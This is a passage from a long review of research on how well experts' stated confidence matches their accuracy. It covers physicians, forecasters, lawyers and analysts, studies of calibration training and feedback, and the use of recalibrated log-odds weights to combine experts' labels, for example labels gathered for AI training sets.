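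The physicians were more confident in their right decisions than in their wrong ones, but only by about 4 points. The researchers also calculated how much of the information behind the decisions went into the confidence ratings, on a measure where 1 means all of it did. The physicians averaged 0.60, similar to results from laboratory tests of perception. The more overconfident physicians were also worse at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones.

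These results give another reason to doubt that fear of missing a case drives physicians' judgments. On average, physicians missed 8.4 of the 30 urgent cases and raised 4.5 false alarms. General practitioners missed 10.6 and raised 2.8 false alarms, while neurologists missed 4.3 and raised 6.8. The physicians were also more confident when they missed an urgent case (84%) than when they raised a false alarm (82%).

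The difference between specialties may come from the patients they normally see. The researchers suggest that neurologists see a higher proportion of headaches that need urgent investigation. Nobody told the participants that half the cases were urgent, and a general practitioner who expects most headaches to be harmless will miss more red flags in such a set, even though that expectation would be reasonable in their own practice. Even this careful design therefore did not give every physician a representative sample of the cases they usually see.

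At the end, the physicians estimated how many of the 60 cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that they underestimated their score by about 10 points on average, much as the Konstanz students did with city pairs. But the preprint also gives a median estimate of 83%, above the median accuracy of 78%. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the underconfidence needs checking before anyone relies on it.

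Specialists can do worse on cases from their own field. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, physicians judging rheumatology cases put the right diagnosis first in 42 of 132 judgments (32%) and among their top three in 55 (42%). The rheumatologists gave themselves a 61% chance of being right when their top three included the correct diagnosis, and 55% when they didn't. Their confidence averaged about 57%, well above either measure of accuracy. The 6-point difference would do little to help a patient decide which diagnoses to believe.

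### Why years of practice don't settle the matter

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, is the broadest survey of this research. It covers 77 studies that measured clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis, of which only 33 analysed calibration. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not analyse calibration, and 20 did not measure accuracy. Some of the 33 found overconfidence, and others found underconfidence, mainly in trainees. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, so counting the results on each side would mean little.

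Studies of physicians have found no consistent gain in calibration from experience. In some, experienced clinicians were better at recognizing complicated cases and lowering their confidence to match, but others found no improvement. Knowledge doesn't clearly help either. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study in dermatology, argues that judging one's own diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. But Aiyer and colleagues describe a study of medical students whose calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of knowledge, and another in which residents' knowledge was not directly linked to their calibration.

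The feedback explanation is consistent with this, because a physician with twenty years' experience may have had very little feedback. A patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or gone to another physician. Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had heard good news. In *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians*, hospital physicians described searching old records to check whether they had been right. One said that the record does not show when the physician finally understood the case. Another thought it was impossible to learn whether every diagnosis had been correct.

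Explaining why physicians' calibration did not improve is easier than showing that feedback would have improved it. Showing that would require studying physicians who learn their results quickly, and the available studies provide little evidence about them. More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, and the largest group of studies concerned general practice. In the headache study, researchers detected no difference in calibration between emergency physicians and those in other specialties, but the groups were small, and emergency physicians often hand patients over before anyone knows the diagnosis.

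Surgeons would be better candidates, since they see some complications within hours. *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision* reports that its physicians stated probabilities that were too high below about 60% and too low above it. They were therefore underconfident at the top of the scale, but the average curve combines surgeons with specialists who may wait years for an outcome. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* lists findings of overconfidence in dermatology, pathology, radiology, internal medicine and dementia. The list shows that overconfidence is widespread, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence is smaller where results arrive sooner.

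The children with pneumonia provide a partial test, because their illness became severe or improved while researchers were following them. Clinicians' judgments separated the more severe cases from the less severe with an area under the curve of 0.747, compared with 0.693 for clinicians with five years' experience or less. Experience came with somewhat better discrimination, as the feedback explanation predicts, but almost any account of expertise would predict the same.

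The evidence lacks a study comparing the same physicians' judgments about outcomes that come soon and outcomes that come much later, much as the St. Louis experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar rain forecasts. Studies with real patients are rare, which makes this comparison difficult. *Real time self-rating of decision certainty by clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and Gordon, 2019) found only nine studies in which clinicians rated their certainty while making decisions.

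### What the role explanation can still explain

Medical culture seems to reward sounding sure. Scientific American describes "sticking to your guns" as an ingrained part of medical training, and Lakhlifi and colleagues point out that a physician who expresses doubt may lose credibility with patients. But in few of these studies did physicians face someone who wanted assurance. If physicians knew the right number and only exaggerated it for an audience, they should have been well calibrated when filling in an online questionnaire about invented patients. They weren't, so the role explanation works only if physicians have absorbed the habit of confidence and keep it in private. Evidence from role-playing law students gives that idea some support, but no study described here assigned physicians to reassure a patient and then measured what they believed.

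The test explanation does better, because it predicts where physicians' overconfidence appears. Accuracy fell from Meyer's easier cases to the harder ones, and from headaches with one red flag to the rest, while confidence stayed nearly level. The amount of overconfidence measured in a study of physicians therefore depends heavily on how many ambiguous cases the study includes. But this explanation doesn't explain the results from the pneumonia clinic, where the patients selected themselves and the physicians' highest probabilities were still badly wrong. Poor feedback is a plausible reason, and so is too little attention to normal findings, which better feedback might or might not correct.

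### What can be compared across professions

The table compares results for physicians with those for the other professions. The weather figures come from Bickel and colleagues, the bridge figures from Keren and from Krawczyk and Wilamowski, the figures for lawyers from Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, and the figures for executives from Ben-David, Graham and Harvey.

| Profession | What they judged | How items were chosen | Feedback in ordinary work | Average gap | Discrimination |
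|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Rain at a station one day ahead | Every day's weather | A day or two | Chance of rain 2–3 points too low | Good: skill score 0.36–0.47 |
| Bridge players | Whether a contract would succeed | Cards dealt at random | Minutes | Almost none for experts; amateurs overconfident | Amateurs: 75% of "certain" contracts succeeded, 40% of "very unlikely" ones |
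| Lawyers | Reaching their own minimum goal | Lawyers picked the case and the goal | Months | 7 points overconfident | Success rose from 48% to 70% between the lowest and highest confidence bands |
| Physicians, real patients | Pneumonia | Patients who came to a clinic | Patchy | Too high: "90%" came true about 15% of the time | Responded to differences between symptoms |
| Physicians, written cases | Whether a headache was urgent | Researchers made half of them urgent | Patchy | 9 points overconfident | Confidence 4 points higher when right |
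| Finance executives | An 80% range for stock returns | The market's actual return | About a year | Range held the answer 36% of the time, 44 points too few | No figure |

Few of these rows allow a fair ranking. The lawyers' 7 points and the physicians' 9 are similar, but the lawyers would have met their goals more often if they had named more cautious ones, and the physicians would have scored worse if they had seen more headaches with a single red flag. The entries under discrimination can't be ranked at all because they are on different scales.

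Forecasters and the physicians at the pneumonia clinic are the best pair to compare because both gave probabilities for real events that no researcher had selected. When they gave a 90% chance, forecasters were right close to 90% of the time and the physicians about 15%. The choice of questions did not create that difference. The difficulty of the task could have contributed, since forecasters may have had better information, but having less information is a reason to give less extreme probabilities, not to say 90%. The comparison can't show whether feedback or role explains the difference, because forecasters and physicians differ in both.

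It is safer to compare groups within a single study, such as faculty and residents judging the same 36 cases, or expert and amateur bridge players. The executives gave ranges, which make almost everyone look less well calibrated, so they can't be ranked against groups that gave probabilities. The closest match to the executives is a pair of Denver forecasters who built temperature ranges in steps and were well calibrated. But the forecasters saw the actual temperature every day, while an executive might see only ten annual returns in a decade.

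## Whether training and feedback can improve calibration

Training could give people feedback that their jobs supply slowly or not at all. A trainer can ask an executive 200 questions in a morning and show the results that afternoon. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, describe a dispute over whether this works. In 1992 Russo and Schoemaker called good calibration "a teachable, learnable skill" and thought timely feedback could reduce overconfidence in almost every profession. Two years later McClelland and Bolger replied that the evidence was not encouraging for outcome feedback alone, which tells people the right answer after each judgment. Many researchers have therefore tried calibration feedback, which shows people how often they were right at each level of stated confidence.

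Researchers also disagree about what people learn from training. It might sharpen their sense of which answers are right, or it might only teach them to say 70% where they used to say 80%. A sharper sense should improve discrimination and help underconfident people too. People could learn to state lower numbers after a single lesson, but that would leave discrimination unchanged and make underconfident people's calibration worse.

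Training people to state lower confidence improves their calibration only if they are overconfident. The engineers in the hard-easy example were 75% confident on both tests but got 85% right on the easy one and 65% on the hard one. If they learn to say 65% every time, they become perfectly calibrated on the hard test but underconfident by 20 points on the easy one. The avoidable part of their Brier score falls from 0.01 to zero on the hard test but rises from 0.01 to 0.04 on the easy one. An engineer who faces both kinds of question equally often would therefore score better without the training.

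### Most of the gain comes at once

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. After every session, the researchers showed each person their calibration curve and scores and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

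Koriat and colleagues, who included both of these researchers, report that overconfidence among the 12 people in the long experiment fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Luck can easily move a score on 200 questions by 3 points in either direction, so detecting a gap of that size takes at least about one session. These people learned little more from the remaining 2,000 questions.

The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. Koriat and colleagues took the sudden gain as a sign that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. But they doubted that this was the whole problem, because someone who has learned what "90%" means should be able to use it on a new subject. People may instead have learned how far to discount their confidence on one kind of quiz.

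Forecasts of real events also improved suddenly in Benson and Önkal (1992), *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. People forecast 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before the last three. Calibration feedback made their probabilities more accurate, but only between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect.

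One other group in that experiment learned its discrimination score, which measures how well probabilities separate winners from losers. Another received a covariance breakdown, which splits the Brier score into parts such as average bias and random scatter. Neither did much better than the outcome group. A forecaster who learns that their discrimination is poor still doesn't know which team will win next week. The feedback did lead people to use rounder numbers.

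Onkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, tested 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each week for four weeks, the students assigned probabilities to six ranges of price change for each of 34 Istanbul stocks. One group saw the latest closing prices, a second also saw the actual changes marked beside its own forecasts, and a third also received its scores and calibration record. Calibration improved in all three groups, but only the third group's overall score improved between the first and last weeks.

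Even that group improved little. On a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all six ranges, its median went from 0.887 to 0.818, while a forecaster who gave every range the same one-in-six chance would have scored 0.833 each week. The equal-chances forecaster's miscalibration also fell, from 0.079 to 0.057, because price changes were more evenly spread across the ranges in the last week. Some of the students' improvement may therefore have come from the market rather than from learning.

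Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, which can make a calibration record misleading. A person might reasonably give each stock a 60% chance of rising while expecting nearly all of them to move in the same direction. That week's record would look poor whichever way the market went. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people without outcome feedback should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if they consider the events independent. They suggest that efforts to train calibration "may be misplaced". This objection is weaker for quiz questions, because their answers don't depend on one another.

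### Knowing more is different from knowing how much one knows

In the clearest test of what training changes, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) showed 84 American undergraduates 100 slides of paintings and sculptures. They gave the students two possible periods for each work, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and the students stated the probability that it came from the later one. Half the slides were easy and half were hard, based on how another group had done on them.

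The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups. The first received personal calibration curves and two to five minutes of advice that stressed avoiding extreme probabilities. The second heard a 30-minute lecture on the art of each period and practised on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. In the table, discrimination is the term from Murphy's formula, so higher is better. A negative number for overconfidence means underconfidence.

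| Slides and training | Overconfidence, before and after | Discrimination, before and after | Share right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard, art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard, no training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy, calibration feedback | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
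| Easy, art lecture | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy, no training | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about 6 points more than no training did, a difference that was barely statistically significant. It had no detectable effect on discrimination. The students who received it mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70% and rarely said 0% or 100%, the most common answers in the other two groups. They had learned to report lower confidence, as the researchers had told them to, and became slightly underconfident on the easy slides.

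The lecture had the opposite effect. Students who heard it got many more of the hard slides right and discriminated better, but on the easy slides their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so the students expected to get nearly everything right. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people studied samples of European and American handwriting without being given any rules, and their overconfidence fell as their accuracy rose.

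The lecture increased overconfidence but was still useful. On the hard slides, the average Brier score fell from 0.287 to 0.233 after the lecture and from 0.293 to 0.259 after calibration feedback. Someone who needs the best possible probabilities should want both kinds of training. Stone and Opel point out that medical and clinical psychology courses teach the signs of illness but seldom teach students how to turn that knowledge into probabilities.

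In an earlier experiment, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found instead that personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel think the method produced this result. Participants could leave questions unanswered, and more than a third of the questions dropped out, which left few judgments per person. The feedback may also have prompted people to use more of the probability scale, which can raise the discrimination score even if they know no more.

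### When learning the answer is enough

Outcome feedback seems to improve calibration mainly when the questions resemble each other, as Keren argued from his work on bridge. Niu and Harvey's review describes two experiments, by Keren (1988) and Subbotin (1996), in which feedback had no effect on calibration for unrelated general-knowledge questions. Winman and Juslin (1993) asked people which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. Participants who were told whether each answer was right lost their initial overconfidence, while those who received no feedback stayed overconfident.

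Feedback can raise confidence as well as lower it. When Subbotin asked people which of two European countries or capitals was larger, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs but had no effect on their overconfidence on hard ones. Stone and Opel describe two experiments that suggest why results vary. Arkes and others (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, probably because their mistakes surprised them. In a vocabulary test by Stankov and Crawford (1997), outcome feedback increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. People in both experiments seem to have adjusted their confidence to match their impression of how they were doing overall, which could be wrong.

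In their first experiment, Niu and Harvey showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. They asked them to forecast the next year's figure and state the chance that each forecast would be within 20% of the true one. Half of the participants learned the actual figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody received feedback on the last ten. The analysis included 87 people.

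| Average over both sessions | Outcome feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast too high by | 0.22 percentage points | 0.38 |
| Random error in forecasts | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Total error, ignoring direction | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence | 24 points | 33 points |

Feedback reduced the tendency to overestimate future inflation, but it added random error that offset the benefit. Niu and Harvey suggest that forecasters saw from the actual figures that inflation looked more erratic than they had assumed, and made their forecasts more erratic to match. The average of many trained forecasters' predictions could therefore improve even if a typical individual's did not, because random errors tend to cancel out.

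Feedback improved calibration by lowering confidence rather than raising accuracy, since forecasts in both groups fell within 20% of the truth only about a quarter of the time. It lowered overconfidence about equally for easy and hard countries, so participants had learned something about their average accuracy but not which forecasts were more likely to be right. Even with feedback, their mean Brier score was 0.29, worse than the roughly 0.19 they would have scored by stating 25% confidence every time.

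The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, at least for the next ten forecasts. This suggests that people had learned, rather than just tried harder because they knew they were about to see the answer. Some of the difference arose because confidence rose from 56% to 60% among people without feedback, while it stayed near 48% among those who received it. In a second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, two rounds of feedback helped as much as ten.

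Training people to give ranges may teach something more useful. In Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, people saw a series of past values and gave a range for the next one and the probability that it would fall within that range. They were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Bolger and Önkal-Atay report that people had mainly learned to judge how much the series varied, rather than simply switching to enormous ranges and very high probabilities. This is the best evidence here that feedback can teach people about their uncertainty as well as lower their numbers. The same lesson, that figures vary more than expected, seems to have misled Niu and Harvey's participants because they had to give a single figure instead of a range.

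### An hour of training that lasted a year

Most of these experiments end within hours or weeks, too soon to show whether the gains last. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, followed forecasters for three years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency, ran the competition, in which five research groups predicted world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Moore and his colleagues belonged to the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited 2,860 volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth.

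The researchers gave some of the volunteers about an hour of training in forecasting. They encouraged these volunteers to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could, and warned them against both overconfidence and excessive caution. The researchers separately varied whether people worked alone or in teams that shared forecasts and comments online.

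The forecasters were overconfident by about 3 points overall, mostly in their most confident forecasts. Moore and colleagues report that the training halved overconfidence over the following year. Trained forecasters in teams were overconfident by 1 point. In an earlier paper from the project, Mellers and others (2014) also found that training and teamwork improved individual performance in the first two years.

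The tournament shows that a short course can have lasting effects on predictions of real events. But halving a gap of a few points removes only a point or two, and nobody knows whether the same hour of training would halve a 30-point gap. The training covered much more than calibration, so it is unclear which part helped. Forecasters made nearly half a million forecasts, but on only 344 questions, so each outcome determined the scores of more than 1,400 forecasts on average. Unlike most lawyers and surgeons, the forecasters had also volunteered to be scored for months.

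### What carries over to working professionals

Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, compared weather forecasters' probability forecasts from the first and second years of an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. Onkal and Muradoğlu cite it, along with a 1985 study by Murphy and others, as evidence that calibration feedback works for forecasters in the field. However, a year-to-year comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of another year's experience.

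Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after three to four hours of commercial online training. The course gave them repeated quizzes with both outcome and calibration feedback. It also taught them to start with very wide ranges, and to imagine their answer was wrong and explain why.

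The course also included the "equivalent bet". Someone who has given a 90% range imagines choosing between two bets for the same prize. The first wins if the true value falls inside the range, and the second is a game of chance that wins 90% of the time. If they prefer the game, they are less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

Analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before and after a training course. Their 90% ranges were too narrow before the course, and the course improved them. On true-or-false questions, the analysts started out underconfident and became more underconfident. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident but did not improve their ability to monitor their own knowledge.

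Training that lowers confidence might make analysts' real reports less useful, because an earlier analysis by Mandel and Barnes of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts found that they were already underconfident. Kelly and Mandel did not test the analysts on intelligence questions. Half of the analysts took the final test within about a day of finishing the course, and the study had no untrained comparison group.

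Calibration feedback doesn't always help, either. Besides the experiment by Sharp and others, Kelly and Mandel list a 2023 study by Doussau and others as an exception. They also mention a 2012 study by Du and others in which people who received both calibration and outcome feedback did no better than people who received only outcome feedback.

The evidence for clinicians is thinner still. Smith and Dumont (1997) described a programme that shows trainee clinical psychologists their record in situations where they are overconfident. Gutierrez de Blume (2022), cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, reviewed 56 studies and found that teaching people learning strategies improved their calibration by 0.57 standard deviations. If calibration scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average trained learner ahead of about 72% of untrained ones. But judging one's own learning is a different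 task from judging a patient. None of the experiments described here gave practising physicians their own calibration curves and then checked their judgments of new patients.

A hospital that used feedback to improve its physicians' calibration would need to find out what happened to every patient, including those who don't return. Suppose a physician makes 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence and is right about 80 of them. All 20 of the misdiagnosed patients come back, but only 40 of the others do. The physician's record will show 40 correct diagnoses out of 60, or 67%, and feedback based on it would make a perfectly calibrated physician underconfident.

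### Writing down why one might be wrong

Prompting people to look for contrary reasons can reduce overconfidence without feedback on past results. When Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down every reason for and against each answer, overconfidence fell by about as much as it did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training. Koriat and colleagues therefore attributed part of the overconfidence to people neglecting contrary evidence.

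But that exercise took about three minutes per question, which would add five hours to a hundred cases. Shorter versions helped less. In the second experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked for one reason against their answer wrote mostly reasons in favour of it, so the researchers excluded them. Among those who gave one reason for and one against, overconfidence fell only from 6.7 points to 5.7, which could be due to chance.

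Results outside that laboratory are also weak. Asking American lawyers why they might miss their goals did not lower their confidence. Kelly and Mandel note that related techniques, such as asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have little support. Their course included such a step, but its effect can't be separated from that of the quizzes and feedback. The full exercise may be worth the time for a few important decisions, but the evidence doesn't support adding a one-line prompt to every case.

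### A training routine

The following routine would suit a professional who makes many similar judgments, such as a radiologist who reads chest scans. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose one kind of judgment and write down a probability before the answer is known. The experiments that Niu and Harvey review suggest that people learn more from related questions than from unrelated ones. It is untested whether this works when answers arrive months later.

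2. Find out the result of every case, or of a random sample if there are too many. The reason is the arithmetic of missing patients, since no training experiment here compared complete records with partial ones.

3. After about 200 judgments, spend ten minutes going over the calibration curve with someone who understands it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff obtained most of their gain from one such session, and Benson and Önkal also saw a single jump. Both used tasks unlike clinical or legal work, and rare diagnoses would need much longer records.

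4. Change only the numbers that the record shows to be wrong, and look at easy and hard cases separately. Stone and Opel's students and Kelly and Mandel's analysts became underconfident, or more so, where they had little or no overconfidence to correct. It is untested whether people can follow separate advice for different kinds of case.

5. Keep studying the subject, and check calibration again after learning something new. Stone and Opel found that a lecture improved discrimination but raised confidence too far on easy slides. Moore and colleagues' training suggests two further habits, which are to start from how often similar events happen and to average several people's estimates. Neither habit has been tested separately here.

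6. For decisions where a mistake would be costly, write out all the reasons for and against before stating a probability. The support comes from Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, with volunteers answering quiz questions, and the lawyers' results are a reason not to expect much.

7. Repeat the check on new cases after six months or a year. Moore and colleagues found that the benefits of training can last that long among volunteer forecasters, but whether they last among busy professionals is unknown. If the same gap keeps returning, whoever uses the judgments can recalibrate them by formula without waiting for the expert to change.

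## Whether experts' confidence should decide how much their labels count

Recalibration matters most when experts disagree and someone has to settle on one answer. Suppose three radiologists read the same scan for an AI training set, and only one sees a tumour. The developer can give more weight to the radiologist who sounds surest (confidence weighting), favour the one with the best record on scans with known answers, or count all three labels equally.

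All three methods rely on an estimate of the probability that a particular radiologist is right about a particular scan. Confidence weighting uses the radiologist's stated confidence, performance weighting uses their past accuracy, and equal counting assumes the probability is the same for every radiologist.

### How much a confident vote should count

Suppose an item has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before any expert votes. Each expert's chance of being right is the same whichever answer is true, and the experts make their errors independently. An expert who is right 70% of the time votes for A with probability 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. A vote for A from this expert therefore multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount.

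Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total weight is the likelier one. No other rule that uses the same information makes fewer errors on average. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes this kind of voting as statistically optimal under quite general assumptions.

| Probability of being right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
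|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

If every expert has the same p, all votes have equal weight and the rule is an ordinary majority vote. But the weight rises steeply as p approaches 100%. One vote at 99% outweighs five at 70%, and a vote at 100% has infinite weight, so no number of less certain colleagues could overturn it. Anyone who uses the formula with experts' own stated confidence has to cap it.

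Suppose one expert labels a case A with 99% confidence and two label it B with 70% confidence each. The two B labels multiply the odds of B by 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44.

| How the developer reads the votes | Odds, A to B | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 99 to 5.44 | A, 95% |
| "99%" from that expert has meant 75% | 3 to 5.44 | B, 64% |
| The same, but the two B experts always make the same mistakes | 3 to 2.33 | A, 56% |
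| All three are right 70% of the time | 2.33 to 5.44 | B, 70% |

The label changes to B if answers given with "99%" confidence are right less than about 84.5% of the time. It changes back to A if the two experts who chose B are always wrong together, perhaps because they trained in the same department, since the second expert then adds no information. An error in either assumption could put the wrong label in the training set.

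Rare conditions need a further correction. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, each radiologist's stated probability presumably already allows for that rate. Adding three radiologists' log-odds would count the rate three times, so the developer has to subtract its log-odds twice.

### Recalibrating the votes

A common way to recalibrate experts' confidence is to fit a straight line to their past results on the log-odds scale:

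ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated confidence and q is the matching accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person has a = 0 and b = 1. For an overconfident person b is below 1, which pulls every figure towards 50%. If a is zero and an expert has been right 75% of the time when saying "99%", b is about 0.24, and the line gives 63% for that expert's "90%" and 55% for "70%". The term a corrects a consistent bias in one direction, such as The Weather Channel's tendency to overstate the chance of rain.

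Machine learning researchers call the version without the parameter *a* "temperature scaling". In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) recommend it when few known answers are available, because it has only one number to estimate.

The developer can fit one line for everybody or a separate line for each expert. A pooled line needs far fewer known answers, but if it has only a slope, it can never change which answer wins, because it shrinks every weight by the same proportion. If everyone in the example had a slope of 0.24, A would still win, with 67% instead of 95%. The developer needs separate lines to tell whether one person's "99%" deserves less trust than another's. A reasonable compromise is to start everyone on the pooled line and adjust each expert's line towards their own record as it grows.

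Estimating an expert's accuracy separately for each band of confidence takes many items with known answers. If the expert is right 75% of the time in one band, the margin of error after n items is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/n). Reducing that to 5 percentage points takes about 290 items. An expert who says "99%" on one item in ten would have to label about 2,900 items to produce 290 in that band. Even then, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, so the weight could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.39. Fitting a straight line across the bands takes fewer items, because results in each band help to estimate the others, but the line will mislead if the real relationship isn't straight.

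The items with known answers may also differ from the rest. If they are easier, the hard-easy effect suggests that a calibration line fitted to them will leave experts overconfident on the hard items, which are the ones they disagree about. Training the experts instead would have the same problem, because it also needs items with known answers.

If an expert's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, the fitted slope will be close to zero and all of that expert's labels will get the same weight, based on their average accuracy, as in performance weighting. If the experts are also equally accurate, the result is equal counting. With enough data, a developer therefore doesn't have to choose between the three methods in advance.

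### Evidence that confidence helps

In simple visual tasks, using people's confidence usually improves group decisions. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* compared votes weighted by reported confidence with plain majority votes. The weighted vote was significantly better for groups of two and of four to eight, and about equal, but no worse, for groups of three and nine. Even-sized groups have the most to gain, because a plain vote can end in a tie that confidence can break. Confidence estimated by a brain-computer interface did better still in every even-sized group, so reported confidence left out some useful information about who was right.

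People deciding together seem to weigh each other's confidence much as the formula does. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* found this by comparing real groups with simulated ones. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* uses a version of the model in which the group's log-odds equal the sum of the members' log-odds multiplied by a constant, plus random error. A constant of 1 gives the formula for independent experts, and a smaller one would suit a group whose members rely on overlapping evidence.

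Combining judgments works less well when some members of a group are much better than others. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to judge which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast, and to discuss any disagreement. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs of very different ability did worse. In the model that fitted these results, people report how sure they are relative to their own usual performance, so "fairly sure" counts as much from the weaker member as from the stronger. Under this model, a pair gains only if the weaker member is at least about 40% as sensitive as the stronger.

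Kurvers and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments*, combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Pooling beat the best doctor in a group when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* reports the same result for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine.

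If three independent doctors are right 75%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right about 80% of the time, more often than any of them. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the hospital should follow the first doctor. Log-odds weights would let the first doctor's vote decide, since that doctor's weight of 2.20 is more than twice the 0.41 each of the others gets, but only if the weights reflect the doctors' real accuracy.

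In medicine, too, groups can outperform individuals without anyone being asked how confident they are. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested three ways of combining radiologists' readings of mammograms: a majority vote, a quorum rule that recalls a patient for more tests once a set share of the radiologists want to, and a weighted version of the quorum rule. All three caught more cancers than single radiologists did. In Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues' *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), pooled diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual diagnoses, and accuracy rose with group size, up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed individual specialists.

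Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a short list of possible answers, as *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* points out. Barnett and colleagues' study is an exception, but it needed human experts to decide whether each diagnosis matched the correct one, which is slow and can produce disagreement.

The usefulness of doctors' confidence may depend on the setting. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* analysed general practitioners' diagnoses of written cases and of actors playing patients. More confident diagnoses were more accurate on the written cases (a regression coefficient of 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.38), but confidence and accuracy were not associated with the actors (−0.01, from −0.24 to 0.21). The two intervals overlap and the studies used different rating scales,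 so the difference could be chance. But a consultation with an actor is closer to ordinary practice, and the results from those consultations don't support trusting the more confident doctor.

Crowd workers label items online for small payments. Oyama and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, noted that some are overconfident, others underconfident and some quite accurate in judging themselves. They therefore estimated how each worker's stated confidence related to accuracy, instead of using the raw scores. This could make the combined labels more accurate, both for images and for yes-or-no questions. The result supports weighting labels by recalibrated confidence, but is little evidence for weighting them by raw confidence.

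### When confidence follows popular opinion

Confidence weighting reduces accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. Asher Koriat tested this in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) by having people answer alone, then pairing them and taking the more confident member's answer. On ordinary questions, this method was more accurate than the better member of the pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it was less accurate than individuals working alone, because the more confident person usually gave the popular wrong answer.

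Koriat argues that people feel sure when the considerations that come to mind mostly support the same answer. Because people share much of their knowledge, most of them think of the same considerations, and they are more confident when they give the common answer, whether or not it is true.

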